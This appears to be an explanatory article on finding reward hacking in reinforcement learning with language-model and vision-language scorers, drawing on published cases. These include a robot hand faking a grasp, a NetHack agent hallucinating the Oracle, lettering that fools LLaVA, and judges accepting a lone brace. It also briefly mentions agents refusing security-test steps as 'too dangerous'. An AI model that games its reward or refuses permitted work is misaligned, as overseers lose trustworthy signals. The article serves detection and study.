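# Finding reward hacking by watching rollout videos and reading generated samples

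## How language and vision-language models score an agent, and why people look at its outputs

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that rates the result, and gradually learns to repeat whatever earned high numbers. Designers have usually written the rating rule themselves or paid people to rate the results. Many now use a pretrained language model, or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text. Such a model can rate things that nobody knows how to measure with a program, such as whether a picture matches its caption. It also makes mistakes, and training pushes the system towards outputs that the model rates too highly. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they have often discovered it by watching videos of the trained system or looking through the pictures and texts it produced.

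### Policies, rollouts and rewards

The system being trained is called the policy. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what actions to take. In practice the rule is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy, such as an episode in a simulator or a full answer to a question. The reward is the number that rates the attempt.

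Training repeats a loop in which the policy produces a batch of rollouts, something scores them, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, collected 256 images per round. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model for 300 steps with 256 answers per step, or 76,800 answers in a single run. The loop can run without a person seeing any of these outputs. Engineers save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and compare everything later with the initial policy, the copy from before the first step. During a run, they normally watch the mean reward plotted against training time.

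### Three kinds of scorer

A scorer is the language model or VLM whose judgement serves as the reward. The simplest kind measures how similar an image is to a sentence. CLIP, the usual choice, consists of one network that turns text into a vector and another that turns an image into a vector of the same length. Its developers trained the two together on captioned images, so that an image and its own caption end up pointing in nearly the same direction. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP to train a simulated humanoid. For one task they wrote the prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling" and took as the reward the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

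$$R(s) = \cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_s}{|\mathbf{u}|\,|\mathbf{v}_s|}$$

Here **u** is CLIP's vector for the prompt, *s* is the state of the simulation, **v**<sub>*s*</sub> is CLIP's vector for the picture that the simulator draws of that state, and θ is the angle between the two vectors. The reward depends on the state only through the picture, so it depends on how the picture looks. With the same robot and task, the humanoid knelt successfully in 36% of rollouts using the simulator's original colours and camera, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% when the camera angle was also improved.

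Newer VLMs produce text, so a designer can ask them questions. Black and colleagues trained an image generator by asking a VLM called LLaVA "what is happening in this image?" and rewarding the generator according to how closely the answer matched the original prompt in meaning. For video, the question is usually whether the robot has done the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) gave a VLM the instruction and sampled frames from an episode, then assigned a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no. Other groups have trained VLMs specifically to grade robots. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two of these, Robometer and RoboReward-8B. Robometer receives eight frames and returns the probability of success at the last one, so events between those frames or outside the camera's view cannot affect its score. RoboReward-8B grades an episode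 from 1 to 5.

For text, the scorer is a language-model judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common arrangement, in which the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns YES (reward 1) or NO (reward 0). This suits questions whose correct answer can take many forms, where comparing strings would be too rigid. Where no reference answer exists, the designer can write a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the rubric is a list of weighted criteria, the judge marks each one 0 or 1, and the reward is the normalised weighted score. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets the first and last gets a reward of 4/6, or about 0.67.

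All of these scorers produce false positives, at very different rates, by accepting bad outputs or scoring them highly. Lyu and colleagues submitted fixed, worthless answers to several judges on 471 mathematics problems. One judge accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of the problems, while another accepted each worthless answer on at most 0.4%.

### Reward hacking and ordinary failure

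Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy reward that training actually uses. Write *J* for the total reward a policy can expect. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

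so that moving from π to π′ looks like progress and is the reverse. Their illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning, whose proxy pays only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1 under the proxy, and cleaning both other rooms earns 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. Scorers of the kind described above invite the same trouble because they squeeze many qualities into one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may then receive the same score.

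Under the somewhat wider working definition used here, reward hacking is gaining a high score from an imperfect reward without doing what the designer wanted, and an exploit is a particular behaviour that does this by fooling the scorer. This definition deliberately includes cases in which the true reward doesn't fall. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts cases in which the true reward stays flat while the score rises because of the judge's biases. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, the true reward improved. They trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of episodes in which it failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points, a problem that checking only for a drop in performance would have missed.

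A policy can also fail without hacking its reward. The humanoid trained by Rocamonde and colleagues never learned to stand on one leg, perhaps because its simulated feet are round, and there is no reason to suspect that it exploited its reward. Its failure to cross its arms is harder to classify. The researchers conjecture that CLIP cannot tell crossed arms from an ordinary standing pose, in which case a humanoid that only stands gets nearly the full reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a poor result counts as reward hacking only if the reward was a reasonable proxy to begin with, and a scorer that cannot detect the position of the arms arguably never was a reasonable proxy for crossing them.

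The reviewer needs to see each output alongside its score to tell plain failures, which score low, from false positives, which are bad outputs that score high. False positives start to look like reward hacking when training makes them more common. Lyu and colleagues tracked the share of answers that were wrong but that the judge accepted. They recorded exploitation only when one pattern's share was at least five percentage points above its starting level at two evaluations in a row, so errors that the judge was making from the start did not count.

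### A rising mean reward with no more success

The mean reward cannot show this distinction. Suppose, for example, that successes score 0.8, plain failures 0.2 and exploits 0.9.

| Kind of output | Score | Share before training | Contribution to mean | Share after training | Contribution to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.8 | 20% | 0.160 | 20% | 0.160 |
| Plain failure | 0.2 | 75% | 0.150 | 20% | 0.040 |
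| Exploit | 0.9 | 5% | 0.045 | 60% | 0.540 |
| All outputs | | 100% | 0.355 | 100% | 0.740 |

The mean has more than doubled, but the policy still succeeds one time in five. All of the gain comes from plain failures that have turned into exploits. In a second run, exploits could stay at 5% while successes climb to about 84% and plain failures shrink to 11%, and the mean would also be 0.74. The mean can't distinguish these runs because one number cannot determine two unknown shares. A person who looked at twenty outputs from each run would very probably see the difference.

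Testing the scorer's accuracy before training does not help much either, because training changes the mixture of outputs. In the example, a success outscores 75 of every 80 bad outputs (94%) before training but only 20 of every 80 afterward, even though the scorer is the same. Luo and colleagues found a real case of this in Robometer. On rollouts from the initial policy, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer episodes alone, the figure was 54%, close to chance. The many easy failures had raised the overall figure enough to hide this weakness.

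Actual training runs show the same divergence. When Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on a nut-assembly task with an unadapted VLM as success detector, the predicted reward rose across five repetitions, but the arm never completed the task. The VLM tended to signal success too early, for example while the arm was still picking the object up. In the drawer experiments, training on Robometer raised the Robometer score by 0.137, while training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised it by 0.062. The second policy improved at least as much at opening the right drawer, so choosing by Robometer score alone would have picked the wrong policy.

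### Why researchers look

The obvious remedy is to plot real success next to the reward. Luo and colleagues could do this because their simulator records the position of every drawer, and Lyu and colleagues could because they chose mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which a rule can check. But both groups were studying scorers. A designer who already has a reliable program for measuring success can train on it and has little need of a VLM. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, says that model-based rewards are used where tasks are too ambiguous for closed-form rules. These scorers are therefore most common where nothing else is available to check them.

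No function could determine whether the humanoid was kneeling, so one member of the team watched 100 rollouts for each task, labelled the time steps, and counted a rollout as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of them. Rocamonde and colleagues admit that the procedure was basic and might be biased, and they published the videos. In a companion article, *VLM-RM*, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) report behaviour that looked like reward hacking with smaller CLIP models and disappeared with larger ones. They still concluded that independent monitoring would be crucial in practical use. Black and colleagues also made a choice by hand, picking the last checkpoint before each of their image generators began to deteriorate.

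Many exploits are obvious to anyone who looks, such as a robot hand that only seems to grasp its object or a picture that has the requested number of animals written on it as text. Statistics can give the first sign of a problem. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a training run had collapsed to answers of fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the content of the answers explained why. The policy was writing little more than "Solution" or a similar opening phrase, and the judge was rewarding it.

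A second, stronger model can partly replace a human reader. In *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger judge from a different model family regrades the policy's answers every 20 training steps. If its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, a constant bias in either judge cannot explain the divergence. But the paper acknowledges that the stronger judge is not ground truth, and a mistake that both judges share would not show up as a gap between their scores. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the gap between the reward and an oracle, which requires having an oracle. Even a trusted checker may depend on human reading. Lyu and colleagues validated theirs against a blind manual audit of 200 answers. The checker and the audit agreed on 195, and the other five were correct answers that lacked the required formatting.

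### The steps of an inspection

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for examining the logs of agents and chatbots. The procedure has five steps when adapted to outputs that a model has scored.

1. Choose the outputs. A random sample gives a fair picture of what the policy usually does. Outputs with extreme or borderline scores, or successes that took suspiciously few steps, are more likely to contain a shortcut.
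2. Look at them, with the score in view, and keep notes of anything odd and where it occurred. Dubois and colleagues remark that researchers are often tempted to rush this step or skip it.
3. Diagnose what is odd. The cause may be an exploit or a plain failure, but it may also be a fault in the environment, such as a missing tool or an unclear instruction.
4. Label a sample according to a written definition. The labels give the exploit rate, which is the share of outputs that show a given exploit at one point in training. A few striking examples cannot supply that figure.
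5. Turn the finding into an automated check that can run over every output, and compare its verdicts with human labels, including on outputs that it did not flag.

The last step usually takes more than one attempt. Dubois and colleagues describe computer-security tests on which the models scored unexpectedly low. When they read the transcripts, they found that some agents were declining key steps as "too dangerous". A search for similar words found a few cases but missed others, because the models phrased their refusals in many ways. The team then built a check in which a language model read each transcript in full and sorted it into one of four grades of refusal.

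## Finding exploits in videos of agents

People find exploits in videos either by watching a rollout and seeing that the behaviour is wrong, or by turning to the video to explain a surprising number. A team that waits for a surprising number will miss every exploit that produces an ordinary-looking one. Published cases include both kinds of discovery, and their scorers include a model of people's preferences, a video classifier, a program inside a game and VLMs.

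### A hand between the camera and the object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one of the best-known cases, from joint work with DeepMind on training agents from people's choices. The agent starts by acting at random. Periodically, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. The system fits a reward function to the choices so far, trains the agent on that function, and then requests choices on more pairs, mainly those where its predictions are least certain. A person taught an agent to do a backflip this way with about 900 choices and less than an hour of work, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

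Another task was to grasp objects. The video shows a robot hand that has moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appears to be holding it. The trick works because a single camera discards depth. In a simple camera with focal length *f*, a point at horizontal position *X*, height *Y* and distance *Z* appears in the picture at

$$(u, v) = \left(\frac{fX}{Z}, \frac{fY}{Z}\right)$$

so every point along one line of sight lands on the same spot. A hand that surrounds an object and a hand that hovers some way in front of it can give nearly the same picture. People preferred clips that looked like a grasp, the reward function reproduced their preference, and the robot learned to produce the picture without the grasp.

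The scorer here was a model of human choices, but a VLM that receives frames from one camera has the same difficulty judging depth. The case also shows that human inspection can fail, since people watched clips of this robot throughout training and their choices taught it the trick. OpenAI addressed the problem without changing the learning method, by adding thick white lines to the scene that made depth easier for the evaluators to judge.

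The 2017 post does not explain how the team noticed the trick. Someone may have spotted the gap between hand and object, or the robot may first have done badly on some other test. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 stories of surprising AI behaviour, 16 of them new first-hand accounts, but for the grasping robot they rely on the original post. They attribute the trick to the evaluators' single viewpoint.

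Their collection does contain a clear account of researchers finding an exploit by watching agents. Jakob Foerster and other researchers were training teams of agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II, with a programmed reward. The reward rose as they expected, so they had no reason to suspect a problem and thought training was going to plan. When they looked at the behaviour, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over the units, and it was fairly good at winning.

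### Poses and gaits that match a description

A robot rewarded for matching a sentence might find a contorted pose that matches it better than the intended one. The humanoid trained by Rocamonde and colleagues is a good place to look for this, because CLIP scored each picture of it separately. One person labelled the videos, and by those labels the humanoid succeeded in every rollout on five of the eight tasks: kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of rollouts, and it never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms.

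For each task, the team evaluated the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. This would tend to favor any checkpoint in which the humanoid had found a pose that CLIP overrated. The five perfect results are therefore fairly good evidence that the reward remained reliable on those tasks, at least for the amount of training the team used.

Rocamonde and colleagues don't describe any of the eight results as an exploit. They attribute the failures to limits in what CLIP can recognize or what the simulated body can do. More work on the prompts and training settings brought no major improvement on the three imperfect tasks. They suspect that standing with hands on hips or arms crossed looks too similar to ordinary standing for CLIP to distinguish them.

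The way the simulator was rendered affected the results a great deal. Its default camera moves with the robot, which can make some tasks impossible to judge, so the team fixed the camera in place, pointing slightly downward at the humanoid. They also gave the robot and its background more realistic colours, which accounted for most of the improvement described earlier on the kneeling task. Similarly, on a much simpler problem in which a car has to reach the top of a hill, the team had been able to train the car only after giving the car and hill realistic textures.

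On that problem they also plotted the CLIP reward against the car's position. With the plain drawing, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but rose unevenly towards it. With textures, and with an adjustment that removed irrelevant parts of the image's vector, it rose much more smoothly. This plot is an easy check to make before training wherever one known quantity tracks progress on the task.

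Accuracy measured in advance was less helpful for predicting what the humanoid would do. The team took individual states of the simulation, had a person label each as kneeling or not, and compared the labels with the rewards from CLIP models of four sizes. Their measure of disagreement for tasks of this kind is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between reward and label, so *D* is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect opposition. Disagreement fell steadily as the models grew. Success did not follow the same smooth course: humanoids trained with the three smaller models never knelt successfully, and those trained with the largest always did. The steady improvement in *D* gave no sign of where that jump would come, and the team had to look at the trained humanoids to find it. The comparison covers only two training runs per model, but the jump from 0% to 100% is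 hard to put down to chance.

Later work on movement gives more reason to worry about odd poses, though documented exploits are scarce. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, point out that running means alternating between poses, but a scorer that compares single images with the word "running" will favour whichever pose matches best, so the robot can score well by repeatedly returning to it. They present this as a flaw in the method. Their own system scores whole videos, rendered from four viewpoints a quarter-turn apart because a robot's limbs can hide one another. They also note that frontal views often score higher because more of the robot is visible.

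*Reinforcement Learning from Wild Animal Videos* (2024) used a video classifier to reward a legged robot for skills such as walking and keeping still. In one failure, the robot made walking motions with only two of its legs and did not move forward, but the classifier rewarded it as if it were walking. A viewer would see the problem quickly if the video included a fixed landmark to measure progress against.

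The researchers also trained the robot with the camera in four positions. It did better at most skills when the camera could see its whole body, but it learned to keep still with the camera in any position. Some angles helped one skill and harmed another, so there may be no single best camera position for a policy that has to learn several skills.

Some faults in movement are hard to see even from a good angle. *PhySA* (Fu, He et al., 2026) asked four commercial VLMs to rate the look of a simulated humanoid's gait. It compared the ratings with joint accelerations measured in the simulator, which no single frame can show. Jerkier clips got higher ratings, with an average correlation of 0.66. The researchers think the VLMs mistake large limb movements for confident walking, and they compare this to people's taste for action in sports videos. If they are right, a human reviewer may share the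 bias.

They also trained humanoids with the VLM's rating added to the ordinary walking reward and without their own correction for jerkiness. Joint acceleration rose by 136%, which looks like an exploit at first sight. But the system requested a new rating only once every 200,000 steps and added the same amount to every step in between. A rating of 6 out of 10, for example, contributed

$$0.5 \times \left(\frac{6}{10} - 0.5\right) = 0.05$$

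per step, whatever the robot was doing. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward cannot favour a particular pose or gait. It mostly changes how much the robot gains by staying upright. The VLMs' preference for jerky motion is well supported, but this experiment doesn't show a policy learning to exploit it. A rating that responded to each movement would be a more serious risk.

### A monster that looks like the Oracle

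The clearest case of a policy that changed how things look comes from NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its world in text characters. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained agents on a mixture of two rewards. One came from a language model, Llama 2, which read pairs of the short messages that the game displays, such as "The door opens.", and chose the more promising of each pair. The team trained a small network to reproduce those preferences as a score. The other reward came from the game environment and paid 50 points for finding a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Leaving out a threshold that removes low-scoring messages, the total was

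$$r = \alpha_1 \frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}} + \alpha_2\, r_{\text{game}}$$

where *m* is the current message, *r*<sub>φ</sub> is the learned preference score and *N* counts how often the message has appeared in the episode. The constants α₁ and α₂ set the weight of each reward, and β controls how fast a repeated message loses its value.

The agent completed the Oracle task in about 30% of episodes. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. But recordings showed that the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine:

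1. It stays alive, often for thousands of turns, until it meets a monster called a yellow mold.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes the character hallucinate. While this lasts, monsters appear as other creatures from the game.
3. It finds another monster and refrains from attacking, even if the monster attacks first.
4. If it survives for long enough, the monster at some point takes on the appearance of the Oracle. The environment detects what looks like the Oracle next to the agent and declares the task complete.

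An ordinary program in the game environment, not the language model, made the flawed check of whether the agent had found the Oracle. The language model's preferences still contributed, because agents trained on the environment's reward alone did not discover the routine. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the language model's reward gave the agent new abilities, which it could then use against the flawed check. They call this misalignment by composition, meaning that combining the rewards leads to unacceptable behaviour even though each reward alone does not.

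The exploit disappeared when the researchers gave Llama 2 a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning. The resulting agent learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. Anyone who changes a prompt therefore can't assume that what they saw in earlier videos still applies. The researchers also tried a stricter task in which success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating, and their method still performed well, though with a lower success rate.

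Dharna and colleagues recount that in this case a surprisingly high success rate led the researchers to analyse the recordings, where they found the trick. (Their account gives the rate as 40%, but the original paper's figure of about 30% is safer.) The recordings contained plenty of evidence, since the status line at the bottom of the screen shows in plain text when the agent is hallucinating. A log of the deepest level the agent reached would also have exposed the trick, but a team needs some reason to check that log.

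*AI Finds A Way* describes a similar case from Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. OpenAI's researchers rewarded an agent for obtaining certain items. A player can make an item appear in the inventory without crafting it by clicking on it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The reward function counted these items as real. The agent learned the trick and collected the reward for a crafting table, but it had no table to put down, so it could not make the tools that came next. A screenshot of the inventory would have looked like success, but the agent's failure to make those tools revealed the exploit.

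In another of their stories, a programmer named Whidden was training an agent to play Pokémon and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent left the first building and then settled in one part of the starting town. Judged by reward alone, it would have seemed to be exploring successfully, but anyone watching could see that it had stopped going anywhere. This behaviour prompted Whidden to study the spot, where animated water, flowers and moving characters together produced an endless supply of slightly new screens. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem.

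### Endings that the scorer misreads

For robots that handle objects, the scorer often has to judge how an episode ended. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) includes three recordings that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data, scored from 1 to 5.

- The first task was to pull out a drawer. The gripper missed the handle and dropped to its right, and the drawer stayed shut. The model gave a 5.
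- In another attempt at the same task, the robot opened the drawer. The model gave a 2.
- The third task was to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. In the last frame the gripper still held the monkey above the towel. The model gave a 5.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers asked the model to describe each video in detail. It named the objects correctly but got the decisive event wrong. In its description of the first video, the gripper closed around the handle and dragged the box. Its description of the second ended with the gripper ready to grasp, before the drawer opened. In its description of the third, the monkey was resting on the towel. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical story from partial evidence. This is plausible, but the descriptions came from a separate request, so they may not reflect how the model arrived at its scores.

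The researchers also trained a real robot arm on these two tasks, using either a person's verdicts, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, or RoboReward 8B, the model they had trained to grade robot videos, as the scorer. The table gives the number of successes in 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 1 | 2 |
| Person | 15 | 18 |
| RoboReward 8B | 10 | 16 |
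| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 2 | 9 |

Training on Gemini's scores added a single success on the monkey task, which could easily be luck. The less accurate scorer clearly did more harm, but the table cannot show how. False positives may have reinforced failed attempts, and low scores for real successes may have weakened the training signal. Lee and colleagues do not report that the robot learned to hover over the towel, or that any such error became more common during training. The three videos are therefore evidence that the scorer misread what happened, but we don't know whether a policy would learn to exploit such errors. Here too, the researchers had the numbers first and used the videos to help explain them.

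Training on false positives can keep an agent from ever completing its task, as happened with the simulated nut-assembly arm of Gumbsch and colleagues. The researchers found the VLM's premature verdicts of success by plotting them beside the simulator's true reward over an episode, so they did not need to watch the arm. Without the true reward, someone would have had to look at how the episodes ended.

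Judging a task complete too early is a serious fault because the early part of a task is usually the easy part. In the main experiments, the VLM judged each episode once, at the end. If it counts a lifted object as success, the policy gets the full reward even when the arm is still holding the object in the air as time runs out, and so has no incentive to learn the harder step of putting the object where it belongs.

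Gumbsch and colleagues measured this tendency with a method that needs only a few successful recordings. They took three demonstrations of each task and, for every time step, made a clip that ran from the start to that step. Nearly all of the shorter clips should count as failures. For a task in which a robot moves a can, the VLM accepted every clip that showed the completed task, but also 26.1% of the incomplete ones.

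They then used a second VLM to rewrite the task instruction repeatedly, keeping a new version whenever it raised

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of incomplete clips that the scorer rejects and TPR is the share of completed clips that it accepts. The small weight on the second term makes false positives far more costly than missed successes. For the can task, the best instruction eliminated the false positives but also rejected 31.2% of the real successes. The score still rose from about 0.75 to 1.01. Policies trained with instructions found in this way generally did better, and on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

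A scorer that passes on demonstrations may still be exploitable, because demonstrations show only competent attempts, interrupted at various points. They contain no hands in front of cameras and few of the other strange states that a policy may reach in thousands of attempts. Testing on demonstrations can detect a scorer that reports success too early, but someone still has to watch what the policy does once training begins.

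### What to check while watching

The cases suggest four checks for a reviewer with a high-scoring rollout on the screen.

1. **Use a second camera angle.** A view at right angles to the first turns lost depth into a visible gap, which would have exposed the robot hand in 2017. In a simulator, the team can save the states and render them again from anywhere. On a real robot, someone has to install the second camera before the run.
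2. **Look for contact and its effects.** If a hand is holding an object, the object should move when the hand does. If a robot is walking, its feet should push against the floor and its body should advance. Where the simulator records contact forces or joint acceleration, it is worth plotting them beside the video, because jerky movement can look lively and impressive.
3. **Examine the final state, then let the recording run on.** A few more seconds will show whether the monkey stays on the towel after the gripper opens, or whether the Oracle turns back into another monster. The reviewer should also confirm that the robot has acted on the right object, since the cabinet robot in the previous section sometimes opened the wrong drawer.
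4. **View exactly what the scorer received.** Fu and colleagues sent their VLM 12 frames at a time, and Gumbsch and colleagues reduced images to 224 by 224 pixels. Llama 2 saw no pictures of NetHack at all, only messages. If a person can't tell from the same material whether the task succeeded, the scorer probably can't either, and the first thing to change is the camera, the frame rate or the resolution.

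## Finding exploits in generated images

Watching a video for a few more seconds can reveal an exploit. Still images don't allow this, but a reviewer can scan thirty of them at a glance and compare them with images generated from the same prompts before training. The exploits depend heavily on the scorer. Training a generator on one scorer may make it oversaturate colours, while training the same generator on another may make it darken every scene.

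### A number written on the picture

An early case comes from Black and colleagues, who used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. They treated each of the 50 steps as an action by the policy and gave one reward for the finished picture. In one experiment, every prompt asked for a specific number of animals.

The reward compared LLaVA's description of each picture with the prompt, using the recall form of BERTScore. This measure relies on a language model to turn every token of both texts into a vector of length 1. If *x* is the prompt and *y* is the description, the score is

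$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i \in x}\;\max_{y_j \in y}\; x_i^{\top} y_j$$

The formula matches each token in the prompt to the closest token in the description, then averages the similarity scores. Suppose the prompt is "six turtles" and LLaVA describes eight turtles. The description already scores fairly well because "turtles" matches and "eight" is close to "six" in meaning, so getting the number right adds only a little. But the training algorithm rescaled the rewards for each prompt by their own mean and standard deviation, so even a small gain could strongly influence training.

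The generator achieved that gain by producing pictures with lettering that loosely resembled the requested number, and LLaVA mistook the lettering for the number of animals. In one picture, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles. Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, a term that earlier research on CLIP used for text in an image that misleads a model about what the image shows.

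The weakness probably comes from how these models learn. LLaVA processes images with CLIP's image network, which was trained to match pictures to their captions. Words in a picture usually predict its caption well. For example, a photograph of a shop with "bakery" over the door is likely to have "bakery" in its caption. A network that relies on lettering will therefore do well in training, and training does little to teach it that a sign can be false. Counting eight overlapping turtles is also harder than reading a word.

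The reward would have risen whether the generator learned to draw the right number of animals or to write the number in the image. Reading LLaVA's descriptions would not have helped much, because a description with the requested number reads the same whether the image contains six turtles or only lettering. A separate program that counted the animals could have detected the mismatch, but someone would still have had to look at the image to learn why the counts disagreed.

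### Later generators and scorers

Both sides of this case have since changed. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could barely spell, but current generators write well. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested many generators on prompts that ask for specific text. SDXL, a generator from 2023, scored 0% and Seedream 4.0 scored 94%. A generator that needed only the right word in its image could now print it neatly.

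The scorers have changed as well, and *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reviews those now in use. HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures. UnifiedReward is a VLM trained to write out a score. ORM (outcome reward model) is a VLM trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. Grounding DINO is an object detector that finds the things named in a prompt and marks where they are.

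A detector should be harder to fool with text in the image, because it has to locate each animal separately. Scorers derived from CLIP may well have inherited this weakness. Hong and colleagues did not test any of these scorers with written numbers, so the question remains open. Researchers have reported only other kinds of defects in the newer scorers.

Researchers have had many opportunities to observe exploits in generated images. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 on Flow-GRPO, a method for training image generators, and its successors. They also claim in their introduction, without measuring it, that image scorers are more prone to reward hacking than text scorers.

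### Oversaturated and darkened pictures

Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on the scorer HPS. The score rose throughout, but the pictures collapsed at around step 160, with severe oversaturation. When they trained the same generator on another scorer, UnifiedReward, the score also rose steadily, but the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Both runs used the same 5,000 prompts and training method, so the different faults must have come largely from the scorers.

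They also graded the trained generators with three scorers not used in training. This is the usual precaution against reward hacking, but here it would have been falsely reassuring.

| Measure | Before training | After training on HPS | After training on UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 | 22.88 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.13 | 6.20 | 6.31 |
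| Meeting the prompt's requirements (%) | 61.30 | 58.77 | 63.62 |

All three independent scores rose in both runs. The last row of the table comes from the team's own benchmark, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each picture against specific requirements in its prompt. That score fell under HPS, but under UnifiedReward every number in the table improved while the pictures grew darker. The scores would be less surprising if the graded copies came from before the worst of the damage, but either way nobody could have detected the darkening from the scores.

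Wang and colleagues trace both faults to the way the training method, GRPO, uses scores. For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of pictures and converts the score *r* of each one into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages pictures like it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four pictures score 0.310, 0.311, 0.312 and 0.313, the mean is 0.3115 and the standard deviation is about 0.0011, so the best picture gets an advantage of about 1.34. It would get the same advantage if the scores were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A gap too small to mean anything can affect training as strongly as a large one. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage. If slightly richer colours raise the score by a thousandth of a point in every group, training will keep making the colours richer.

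Their remedy is to compare the pictures in pairs and reward each one by the share of comparisons it wins. In a controlled test, they kept UnifiedReward as the scorer and only converted its scores into win rates. This substantially reduced the drift towards darkness, so how the scores are used matters as well as which scorer produces them.

Their explanation is less convincing than the result. They say the method works because win rates are more spread out, but GRPO divides by the spread whether it uses scores or win rates. Four pictures in a strict order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the best one again gets an advantage of 1.34. Ranking does remove the extra weight that one unusually high score would carry, which may be part of why it helps.

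### Faces, lettering and changes too small to see

In *E-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS and got overly saturated pictures. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures fit their prompts, fell from 0.388 to 0.355. When they added CLIP as a second reward, HPS, CLIP, PickScore and ImageReward all ended above their starting values.

Even so, human faces or humanoid shapes appeared where they did not belong in some pictures, including those for the prompt "A jellyfish sleeping in a space station pod" and for another describing alien flowers in front of mountains. Zhang and colleagues attribute the faces to biases in the scorers. That is plausible, since people may have favoured pictures with faces when they made the choices from which HPS learned. But the paper gives no count of such pictures before and after training, so the faces are only grounds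 for suspicion.

A reviewer also needs the prompt to recognise this fault. The same paper includes the prompt "A spoon dressed up with eyes and a smile", for which a face is right. When the prompt was a papaya dressed as a sailor, a generator trained with an older method drew a person holding a papaya. Anyone who saw that picture without the prompt would find nothing wrong with it.

Rewards for legible text have produced a different imbalance. These rewards run a text-recognition program on the picture and check whether it finds the words the prompt requested. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, observed that they lead to pictures that emphasise text too much. The rest of the picture suffers. Misshapen letters would be odd here, because the program has to be able to read them, whereas the misspelt turtles came from a reward for descriptions.

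With such a reward, Flow-GRPO raised the text accuracy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.58 to 0.91. Twelve expert evaluators then compared pictures from the original and trained generators, and judged the trained one worse in both attractiveness and technical quality. Training on PickScore also lowered technical quality, which the evaluators defined to cover distortions and other visible defects.

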